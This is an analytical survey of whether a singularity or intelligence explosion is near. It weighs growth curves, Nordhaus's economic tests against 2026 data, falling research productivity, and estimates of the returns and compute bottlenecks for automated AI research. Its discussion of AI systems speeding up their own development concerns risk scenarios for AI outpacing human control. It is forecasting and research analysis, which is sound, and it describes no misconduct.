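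To show that acceleration is much older than computers, Kurzweil plotted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. One axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the other shows how long the next one took to arrive. On logarithmic scales, the points lie close to a straight line. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* treats the series as a curve with a true mathematical singularity and tries to use it to date the next great turning point in the history of the universe.

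But the pattern could come from the way people write history. A historian may count one event from 1,000 years ago as important, another from 500 years ago, another from 250 years ago, and so on. The gaps then shrink towards zero at the date the historian is writing. People in 1500 could have drawn a similar chart ending in their own time if they had remembered recent events in more detail than distant ones. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber found a similar convergence in his own list of historic events. In the volume edited by Eden and colleagues, he asks whether it is only a by-product of how people remember the past.

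### Modis and the S-curve

Theodore Modis supplied much of the data for this chart. As Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* recounts, he combined lists of milestones from thirteen sources, one of them his own. He fitted a logistic curve to them and found that change was fastest around 1990. He thinks milestones should now start to come further apart. In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book, Modis (2006) says he avoided the movement around the singularity because it sounded unscientific.

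If Kurzweil has mistaken the start of a logistic curve for an exponential one, as Modis argues, the remaining growth is limited. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) tries to estimate it using Kurzweil's "knee", the point at which a trend begins to look explosive. Modis argues that the knee can be no higher than about 13% of the curve's ceiling. At that level, the matching exponential is already 15% above the logistic curve, and output can grow only about eightfold more. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis therefore puts the remaining growth at about a factor of ten.

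This estimate depends on the curve having already begun to bend. An exponential curve has no natural knee, since the place where it seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the graph. Early data reveal very little about the ceiling either. If $E$ is the exponential and $M$ the ceiling, the matching logistic curve is

$$Y = \frac{ME}{M + E}$$

| Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 |
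|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.99 |
| 100 | 50 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 909 |

Each row is ten times the last, which takes about 116 years at 2% growth. In the first two rows, the three curves differ by less than 10%. If the data have errors of that size, all three curves fit, although one levels off at 100, another levels off at 10,000 and the third never does. A good exponential fit is therefore not evidence that growth will continue or that it has a low ceiling. A ceiling a million times the present level would allow almost anything people mean by a singularity.

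Vinge and Kurzweil wrote the printed replies to Modis's chapter. The objection is less damaging to Vinge, whose 1993 argument was about the arrival of superhuman intelligence. That could happen even if computing power were levelling off, provided it levelled off high enough. Kurzweil already accepted in his 2005 book that individual technologies follow S-curves. He argued that a new technology begins its own curve as the old one flattens, as transistors did after vacuum tubes, so the series as a whole stays exponential. The dispute is then about whether there will always be a successor, which past successions cannot guarantee.

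Modis also listed signs that a slowdown had begun. He wrote in 2012 that American output no longer grew exponentially, that improvements in computer chips were approaching their limits, and that the number of internet users had stopped growing for the time being. The number of users has more than doubled since then, which shows how easily a pause can be mistaken for a lasting limit.

Modis later compared his forecast with events. He calculated that an exponential trend would have produced great milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, while the logistic curve put the next one at around 2033. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he sees no sign of those three and suggests that the 2033 milestone could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and other fields. The test is weakened by its reliance on judgement about what counts as a milestone. Anyone who thinks AI has already passed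 one would say it came too early for the logistic curve.

### Has the pace of invention already slowed?

In 2005 the American physicist Jonathan Huebner divided the number of important innovations in each period by world population. He used a published history of science and technology with more than 7,000 entries and found that the rate per head peaked in 1873. Kurzweil called the list arbitrary. The futurist John Smart objected that much modern innovation happens inside machines and systems, where historians hardly notice it. A list of important innovations is also likely to miss recent ones whose importance is not yet clear. Even if Huebner's count is right, the total number of innovations could still have risen, because population has grown more than fivefold since 1873. The total matters more for growth, since everyone can use the same idea. But a fall per head suggests that each new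 idea takes more people, which makes a runaway process harder to sustain.

Plebe and Perconti accept that human-like machine intelligence is possible, but in their chapter for Eden and colleagues they argue that progress has recently been slowing in neuroscience and AI, the research that is supposed to produce the singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of the intelligence explosion, wrote the printed reply. In the same volume, Schmidhuber reported that neural networks had begun to match people on some practical tasks. The following decade of AI research supported his view, so the slowdown that Plebe and Perconti saw in 2012 is no longer good evidence about AI.

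Chaisson accepts that change is accelerating. He measures a system's complexity by the energy that flows through each gram of it every second. By this measure, human brains, society and modern machines are now the most complex systems on Earth, with similar values. Chaisson expects a technological singularity but denies that it will be special, because the universe has passed through many comparable transitions, including the origin of life. He disputes the singularity's unique importance more than its effects. Most people who use the word would still call a change as great as the origin of life a singularity.

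## Do economic statistics show a singularity approaching?

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Nobel prize-winning economist William Nordhaus (2015) worked out which figures in the national accounts should change if information technology were about to push growth past 20% a year, and then checked them for the United States. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near". He revised the paper in 2017 and published it in a journal in 2021.

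Cheap computing does not by itself make an economy grow fast. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. But people also need other goods, such as food, and firms also need labour, energy and materials. The effect on growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between information and other goods in consumption, or between information and other inputs in production.

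### Two routes from cheap computing to fast growth

On the demand side, the case for a singularity depends on how consumers divide their spending. Nordhaus imagines an economy with two goods, information and handicrafts. Productivity rises by 10% a year in information and not at all in handicrafts, so information gets steadily cheaper. If the elasticity of substitution between the goods is $\sigma$, the ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts grows by $(\sigma - 1) \times 10\%$ a year, or 2.5% at an elasticity of 1.25. When the elasticity is above one, information gradually takes up nearly all spending, and the growth of total consumption approaches 10% a year. When it is below one, spending shifts to handicrafts and growth falls towards zero, a pattern known as Baumol's cost disease.

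Even in the favourable case, growth would rise slowly. Computers made up about 2% of American consumption in 2000. With an elasticity of 1.25, the share would reach 2.6% ten years later, close to what happened, and would add only 0.06 percentage points to annual growth. Total consumption can also never grow faster than the fastest-improving good, so Nordhaus (2017) stopped calling the demand-side route a singularity.

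The supply-side route has no such limit. Output comes from labour $L$ and capital $K$, and technical progress improves only the quality of capital, $A$:

$$Y = F(AK, L), \qquad \frac{dK}{dt} = sY - \delta K$$

Here $s$ is the share of output that people save and invest, and $\delta$ is the share of capital that wears out each year. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, firms replace workers with information capital, and capital's share of income approaches 100%. Output then becomes almost proportional to effective capital, $Y \approx cAK$. If $A$ improves at a constant rate $h$, output grows at the rate

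$$g = h - \delta + scA$$

Since $A$ grows exponentially, the growth rate eventually does too. This equation has no finite-time singularity, but growth passes 20% and any other threshold.

In Nordhaus's simulation, the workforce is constant, capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. After about 70 years, growth exceeds 200% a year, the top of his chart. Wages are also rising by 200% a year in year 80, although workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. In the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, Robin Hanson points out that innovation never speeds up in this model. Growth accelerates because the economy produces machines that replace labour.

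The wage boom depends on treating all workers as alike. If machines could perfectly replace unskilled workers but not skilled ones, unskilled wages would fall along with the price of machines. Nordhaus compares unskilled workers to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, people with a rare gift for adding columns of figures quickly, whose skill lost its value when calculating machines arrived.

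### What the tests found

The 2015 version has one demand-side test and six supply-side tests.

| Test | Sign of an approaching singularity | American data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Spending shifts towards goods that get cheaper | It shifted slightly away from them, 1929–2012 | Negative |
| 1 | Productivity growth rises | 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, with a slight downward trend | Negative |
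| 2 | Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Up about 0.2 points a year since 1990, and almost 0.5 since 2000 | Positive |
| 3 | Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages at an increasing rate | Down 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in 1990–2000, 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| 4 | The capital stock grows much faster than output | It grew more slowly than output in all three periods | Negative |
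| 5 | Information capital rises towards 100% of all capital | 4.6% in 1960, 9.1% in 1990, 10.1% in 2012 | Positive |
| 6 | Wage growth rises | 2.3% a year in 1960–1990, 2.6% in 1990–2000, 1.5% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

The figures for test 5 add information-processing equipment to intellectual property such as software and research.

For the demand-side test, Nordhaus compared prices and spending in 89 categories of consumption. The shift away from goods that were getting cheaper took only about 0.1 percentage points off annual growth. Results for information technology were mixed. As prices fell, internet services quickly gained a larger share of spending, but video and photographic equipment lost share.

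Both positive results imply that a singularity is still far off. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time when capital's share of income passes 80%. Nordhaus calculates that capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years, if it kept rising at its pace since 2000. Information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level. He calls such projections primitive and notes that the rise in capital's share may partly reflect housing and measurement errors.

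In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus dropped the tests of capital prices and wages and added two others. The first is whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one. Recent estimates range from 0.7 to about 1.25, and Nordhaus's own estimates for 1948–2014 fall on both sides of one, depending on whether he allows for a steady bias in technical progress. He calls this result ambiguous, although the model's outcome depends on it. The second is whether productivity is growing rapidly outside the information industries, and he finds that it is not. In this version, two of the six supply-side tests are positive, three are negative and one is ambiguous.

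The journal version, Nordhaus (2021), differs little in substance from the 2015 version. A summary in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* lists the same six supply-side tests with the same results. Nordhaus is more cautious in the introduction, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces. He now calls his conclusion "tentative" and presents the tests as a source of early warning signs.

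### The same indicators in 2026

Productivity growth has improved since Nordhaus wrote. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% a year between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. But 2.1% is also the average since 1947, so growth has returned to normal after a slow period. Growth also has not sped up as AI has improved. For all businesses, including farms, productivity grew by 3.0% in 2024, 2.2% in 2025 and 2.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

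Nordhaus's test uses total factor productivity, a stricter measure than labour productivity. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that a temporary surge in investment can raise labour productivity and give a misleading impression of an economy's long-term prospects.

Labour's share of income was 53.8% at the end of 2025, a record low at the time, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in March 2026. By the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 52.9%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The remaining 47.1% goes to capital in Nordhaus's broad sense, which includes profits, interest and depreciation. If capital's share rises by 0.47 percentage points a year, the trend he used, it will reach 80% in about 70 years, close to his original date. If it keeps rising as fast as it did in the first half of 2026, it will reach 80% in about 18 years.

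The faster projection is not credible, because much of the recent change comes from inflation. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay in the business sector rose by 3.6%, while the price of what businesses produce rose by 4.7% and productivity by 2.1%, so labour's share fell by about 3% of its value. If prices had risen by 2.4%, as they did in 2025, it would have fallen by about 0.9%. In Nordhaus's model, by contrast, labour's share falls because machines replace workers, while real wages rise quickly.

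Real wages show no sign of an approaching singularity. Nordhaus measures them by dividing hourly pay by the price of output, and by that measure they fell about 1% over the year. Since 2017, they have risen about 1.3% a year, more slowly than in any of the three periods he examined.

Tests 3, 4 and 5 depend on the capital stock, and the productivity release has no figures on it. Heavy investment in AI should raise the share of information capital, but that share would have to grow eightfold from its 2012 level to reach 80%. Test 3 compares the price of capital goods with wages, so slow wage growth makes a positive result less likely unless equipment gets cheaper quickly.

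It is too early to credit AI with the improvement in productivity. The faster growth began three years before the release of ChatGPT, and the period includes the pandemic, when many firms reorganised their work. ColoradoBiz's *US third quarter productivity growth unrevised* reports that economists saw AI investment boosting output in 2025 while hiring slowed. But building data centres counts as output even before anyone uses them to work more productively. Syverson (2026) compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, but treats its effect on productivity as an open question. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and a new method of invention. They take this as a sign of faster future productivity growth.

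### Gordon's great inventions and a public bet

Robert Gordon, an economic historian of the United States, thinks the fast growth of the twentieth century came from a few great inventions, including electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water. Their largest benefits, such as the replacement of horses with motor vehicles in cities, could come only once. He therefore explains the slow years without reference to measurement or delay, and concludes that rapid growth was an episode, not the normal condition of a modern economy. *The Coming Productivity Growth* (2021) summarises his view as being that there was little growth before 1800 and there might be little in the future.

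Gordon's productivity growth figures, which Nordhaus charted by decade in 2017, form an inverted U. Growth in total factor productivity accelerated from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s, and has been slow since 1970. Computers interrupted the decline for about a decade. According to *Understanding and Addressing the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock, 2020), Gordon views that boom as a "onetime dividend" from installing computers across the economy.

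| Period | Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1891–2007 | Output per head | 2.0% |
| Decade to 2005 | Labour productivity | over 2.8% |
| 2007–2019 | Labour productivity | 1.5% |
| 25 to 40 years after 2007 (Gordon's forecast) | Labour productivity | 1.3% |
| 2019 to mid-2026 | Labour productivity | 2.1% |

In *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, Gordon (2014) forecast that output per head would grow slowly, by 0.9% a year, partly because an ageing population works fewer hours per person. In *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, Gordon (2018) calculated that total American growth fell from 3.2% a year in 1970–2006 to 1.4% in 2006–2016, and that productivity explained only half of the fall. Growth can therefore slow even when technology improves greatly, if fewer people work.

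Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the best-known optimists about AI and productivity, made a public bet with Gordon that productivity in private business outside farming would grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029 (*AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*). Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) reported that productivity had grown by 2.7% in 2024, well above the 1 to 1.5% typical since the early 2000s.

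Brynjolfsson was ahead in mid-2026, with average growth of 2.1% over six and a half years. For Gordon to win, growth would have to average less than about 1.2% over the remaining three and a half years. That is only slightly below his own long-run forecast, so he might lose even if growth slows as he expects. Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's co-author, who wrote the post on the bet, says Brynjolfsson has not yet claimed victory.

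The bet is a better test of Gordon's pessimism than of whether a singularity is approaching. Brynjolfsson would win with growth of 1.9% for a decade, which is less than a tenth of Nordhaus's threshold. Gordon's account also does not rule out a singularity, because people or machines may still make inventions comparable to past ones, even though each of those could be made only once.

### Could official statistics be missing the growth?

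In 2015 Hal Varian, then chief economist at Google, argued that Silicon Valley was producing an explosion of productivity that statisticians did not know how to measure. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If a phone gets better at the same price, they should record a fall in price. When they miss the improvement, they underestimate output. Free services such as online maps add nothing directly to measured consumption, however useful people find them.

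Nordhaus replies that most of the possible error would soon show up in the productivity figures of other industries, because businesses bought 77% of the information technology sold in the United States in 2002. If unmeasured improvements in software helped an airline carry more passengers with the same aircraft, for example, the airline's measured productivity would rise. Nordhaus therefore examined industries outside information technology in the 2017 revision. Between 1987 and 2014, total factor productivity grew by 8% a year in computers and electronics, but he found no general acceleration elsewhere.

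He made a deliberately generous estimate for the part that consumers buy. Consumer spending on information technology is about 2.5% of output. If statisticians underestimated productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, he says, they would underestimate total productivity growth by only 0.025 points. But 10% of 2.5% is 0.25 points, ten times his figure. The slip appears in both the 2015 and 2017 versions.

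Nordhaus's estimate for free internet services has a similar problem. He assumes that 245 million adults spend an hour and a half a day online, a third of it for personal purposes. He also assumes that each personal hour is worth \$18 and replaces an activity worth half as much. He puts the total at \$135 billion a year, or 0.7% of output, but his assumptions give about \$400 billion, or about 2% of output. Spread over the 20 years from 1995, that would raise annual growth by about 0.1 percentage points instead of his 0.04.

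The corrections matter for the dispute between Gordon and Brynjolfsson because an error of a third of a percentage point is more than half the difference between productivity growth of 1.5% and 2.1%. They do not show that a singularity is approaching, since growth of 2% would still be far below 20%.

The missing value also does not necessarily explain why growth slowed after 2005. Measurement error can explain a slowdown only if the error has grown. Earlier statisticians missed much of the benefit of antibiotics, anaesthetics and indoor plumbing, and Gordon argues that they missed far more than statisticians now miss from information technology. Counting the full benefit of everything people use also creates a problem, which Nordhaus illustrates with water. Nobody can live without water, so its total value is as large as the value of life itself. National accounts avoid this problem by valuing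 goods at what people pay for one more unit.

Two of his tests, capital's share of income and the share of information capital, hardly depend on this debate. Both compare sums of money in the same year, so errors in price indexes have little effect on them. These are the two positive tests, and both shares are changing slowly.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, doubt that mismeasurement is the main reason why impressive technology and weak productivity figures appeared together. They favour the explanation that the gains are delayed, because firms need years to retrain workers and reorganise around a new technology, and much of that effort looks like a cost until it produces returns. If they are right, weak figures today do not rule out a strong recovery later, though that recovery would still be much smaller than a singularity.

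### Would a sudden change show up beforehand?

A more serious objection is that the tests may look for a gradual process when the real one would be sudden. Nordhaus's data describe an economy in which people still did almost all the work that required intelligence. If growth takes off only once machines can replace them, earlier figures are little help in predicting when that will happen. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion accepted the tests as evidence against an early singularity, but objected that they use a short run of data and a model with strong assumptions. Hanson also stresses that Nordhaus's is only one possible model of a singularity.

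Nordhaus expects warning signals well before labour loses its economic role, and his model produces them. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, the ratio of capital income to labour income grows one fifth as fast as effective capital per worker. If effective capital per worker grows by 12% a year, a capital share of 40% rises by about 0.6 percentage points a year, not much faster than the actual trend since 2000. But output would already be growing by almost 5% a year with no additional workers. The United States has had a similar rise in capital's share without that growth, so weak productivity growth is the best evidence that the country is not in the early stages of his scenario.

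An explosion that starts in AI research could be much faster, taking less than two years in the example in section 2. Productivity figures are too slow and too uncertain to give much warning of it. In August 2026, for instance, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of annualised productivity growth in the first quarter from 0.3% to 0.8%. The early signs would be in the speed of AI research, and researchers at AI companies might see them before economists do.

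Before the whole economy could grow by 20% a year, though, firms would have to order and install many machines. The spending would show up in investment data while total growth was still below the threshold. The length of this warning would depend on how quickly firms could build the equipment, and might be a few quarters rather than the decades in Nordhaus's simulation.

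## Does research get harder faster than machines can speed it up?

An intelligence explosion needs research to keep speeding up, but economists who study research have mostly found that, in one field after another, each improvement takes more work than the last. If AI research follows the same pattern, machines that improve themselves could run out of easy improvements before progress accelerates.

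### The falling productivity of research

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb collected the best-known evidence in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. They calculate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so spending on equipment also raises the number. In Romer's model, a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at a steady rate, so research productivity would stay constant.

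"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports a steep fall in research productivity, the growth produced by a given amount of research effort. American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, yet total factor productivity now grows more slowly than it did then. Economy-wide research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, held between 1971 and 2014 only because research effort grew 18-fold. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat rose at a fairly steady pace while spending on improving them multiplied. The years of life saved per published cancer trial rose until the mid-1980s, then fell by more than four fifths by 2006.

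*Against the singularity hypothesis* cites other studies that also suggest research is getting harder. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and in the 2000s it produced less than one. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields slowed by 15%.

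Research may get harder because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones added another explanation, which he called the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have to learn more before they can add to it. He found in American patent records that inventors were getting their first patent at older ages, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. An AI system largely escapes this burden because it can copy what another system has learned, but it still faces harder problems once the easy ones are solved.

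In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk suggested that discoveries were also becoming less important. They scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents by how later authors cited them. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors cite it without citing its predecessors, and as consolidating if they cite both. The average disruptiveness score for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010.

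In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues challenged the data. A paper with no recorded references gets the highest score once someone cites it, because there are no earlier references for the citing paper to share. Many older papers lack references only because the database missed them, and most of the decline disappeared when Holst's team excluded these entries. Park and his co-authors replied that a decline remains after correcting for the problem. This dispute doesn't affect the evidence on research productivity, which comes from spending and results, not citations.

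### Why this does not settle the matter

Falling research productivity means each researcher achieves less, but progress can still speed up if machines do the research and their number grows as the technology improves.

Moore's law is the most famous case of falling research productivity, yet its returns to research, $r$, were far above one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. Dividing the first number by the second gives an $r$ of about 5, compared with about 0.3 for the American economy as a whole. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled research effort, progress would have accelerated. This could not happen in reality, partly because much of the effort consisted of expensive equipment.

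In section 2, progress accelerated if $r = \lambda/\varphi$ was above one. The time that each doubling of technology takes shows why. Twice as many machine researchers make progress $2^{\lambda}$ times as fast, but the harder problems slow it by a factor of $2^{\varphi}$. If $T_n$ is the time the $n$th doubling takes, then

$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = 2^{\varphi - \lambda}$$

Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last when $r$ is above one. The table compares two cases in which the first doubling takes a year and researchers never duplicate each other's work ($\lambda = 1$).

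| After ten doublings | $r = 1.25$ | $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Machine researchers | 1,024 times as many | 1,024 times as many |
| Research productivity | 1/256 of the original | about 1/5,800 of the original |
| Growth rate of technology | 4 times as fast | about one sixth as fast |
| Time for the next doubling | 3 months | 5.7 years |

Research productivity falls sharply in both cases, but with $r = 1.25$ the number of researchers grows faster than productivity falls. Data on falling research productivity therefore cannot rule out an explosion without an estimate of $r$ for AI research.

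### Estimates for AI research

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated $r$ for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They measured research effort by the number of published papers, and progress by how much less computation a program needed to reach the same performance. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two areas are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so $r$ could plausibly be below one in either.

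Chan and his co-authors, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate what such returns would mean if machines did all the research. They assume that the efficiency of AI software now doubles every 4.5 months and that each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast, so a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

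That timetable uses a $\lambda$ of 1.40, although duplicated work should keep $\lambda$ at or below one. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic but hope that the ratio $r$ is still about right. Even if it is, the timetable changes with $\lambda$. With the same $r$ of about 1.4, a tenfold acceleration takes almost two years if $\lambda$ is one, and more than three and a half years if it is 0.5.

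The estimates could be too high because the data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains only when developers have a lot of computing power. If computing power stopped growing, such discoveries might be worth less. But the estimates could be too low because the counts of papers leave out ideas from neighbouring fields. If research in those fields grew more slowly, the true returns are higher. The estimates also mostly ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, and including these could raise the returns.

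Another problem is that running more copies of an AI system does not make the system better. Ho and Whitfill remark that unlimited copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would hardly change the world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research a given computer can do on tasks AI has mastered, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do. If only efficiency improves, progress still has to wait for people to finish the remaining tasks, while improving capability alone spreads the same computers over more tasks. An explosion needs returns above one on both measures.

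His central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. It occurs in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Estimates of the speed of efficiency progress differ tenfold between sources, so the 49% mainly reflects uncertainty about that speed. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments.

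### Computing power for experiments

Researchers have to train models to test new ideas, and adding machine researchers does not increase the supply of computers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI could already run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. They would have to share the computers available for experiments.

How much this matters depends on how easily research labour and computing power can replace each other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. When they measured computing power in raw operations, they got an elasticity of 2.58, which means that careful thought can easily replace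 experiments. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could afford, they got about zero, which means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. If the elasticity is near zero, software alone could produce an intelligence explosion only if ideas became easier to find over time.

Their data cannot show which of these answers is right. They had 27 observations from four companies and assumed that spending on research computing was always a third of spending on training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The exact ratio would not affect the result if it had stayed constant, but no one outside the companies knows whether it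 did.

Ho and Whitfill also consider an intermediate case, with an elasticity of one. They estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of research costs. If computing power is fixed and only labour grows, effective returns fall by two thirds, from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. Their alternative estimate, from OpenAI's staff and spending, is about 0.96 even before this correction. Limited computing power is therefore a stronger objection to a software explosion than falling research productivity.

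A limit on computing power could still allow a large acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.83, at which unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold, so that a year of progress would take about 12 days. Progress would not keep accelerating, however.

Over a longer period, AI companies can also use their revenue to buy more computers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic feedback along with feedback between fields of research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

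### How strong is the feedback now?

Staff of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, worked with other economists on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people mean different things by it. METR explains in a note on the paper that some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only to feedback that makes growth faster than exponential.

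The paper instead examines "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning AI progress that speeds up even when outside inputs such as human labour and training computers stay constant. It uses "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. It calls research automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost. By these definitions, Good was wrong to infer an explosion from machines that can design better machines, because diminishing returns or a bottleneck could still prevent it.

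Their models are diagrams in which arrows connect inputs to results. Each arrow has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which the result changes when the input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the loop's strength. The basic loop runs from better algorithms to more capable AI and back, and more detailed versions add experiments, data and spending on new computers.

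In one version, AI gets better at research on algorithms but not at most other economically useful work, so software progress could accelerate without economic growth doing the same. In another, AI can improve only some algorithms. Software that already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, for instance, can improve only by a factor of two. The result is a growth spurt that stops when progress depends on something else.

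For the basic loop, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

$$r \times \varepsilon_{RC} \times \varepsilon_{CA} > 1$$

Here $\varepsilon_{RC}$ is the response of research effort to AI capabilities, and $\varepsilon_{CA}$ is the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency. The paper measures capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and estimates $\varepsilon_{CA}$ at 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. It sets $r$ to one because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Progress would then sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

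The researchers estimate that the actual effect is about 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive, and spreading that gain over the 16 points gives the 9% estimate. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be strengthening.

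That conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. One estimate the paper lists puts total algorithmic progress at tenfold a year. With that figure, $r$ would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so the condition would already hold. A METR survey of technical workers supports the conclusion, however. They reported becoming only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would mean about 2% to 4% per point. An average over 16 points also doesn't show whether the rate has changed recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the gain per point would just reach the original threshold. In its note, METR says it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

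The laboratories' other figures are also self-reported, and most of them measure how much companies use AI rather than how much faster research goes.

| Self-reported measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did with only high-level human supervision | about 1% to 26% in roughly half a year, to August 2026 |
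| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | about eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
| How often Anthropic's AI made better research decisions than people | 50% for its 2025 models, 64% in April 2026 |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used to run coding AI | 100-fold in six months, to July 2026 |

Anthropic notes in its post on the 26% figure that its own models made the ratings. More code also does not necessarily mean more progress, because much of it may be work that nobody would have paid an engineer to do. OpenAI's 100-fold increase is in research input, so if progress did not speed up to match, that would be evidence of lower returns. The measure of research decisions is more informative, because choosing what to try next is one of the harder parts of the job to automate.

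Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI is speeding up research but expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential. AI agents are good at improving one measurable result, whereas a good researcher must make many improvements work together. Running more agents also brings diminishing returns, because similar models tend to propose similar ideas and few people can think of 300 useful tasks for them every day. The shortage of tasks would disappear if AI learned to choose them itself, so the argument is stronger for current systems than for later ones.

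### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants that AI may reach human-level intelligence but doubts that it could then keep improving at an accelerating rate until it was several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He gives five reasons: extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can stop growth, resources and physical laws set limits, and intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

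He argues that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement. But the number of machine researchers also compounds over those rounds, and he does not compare the two. Moore's law, his main example from computing, had returns of about 5.

His point about bottlenecks is stronger. If a program has ten equally long parts and nine of them become instantaneous, the whole program runs only ten times as fast. Experiments could limit the speed of AI research in the same way. Physical limits will also eventually push $r$ below one, as Chan and colleagues accept, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

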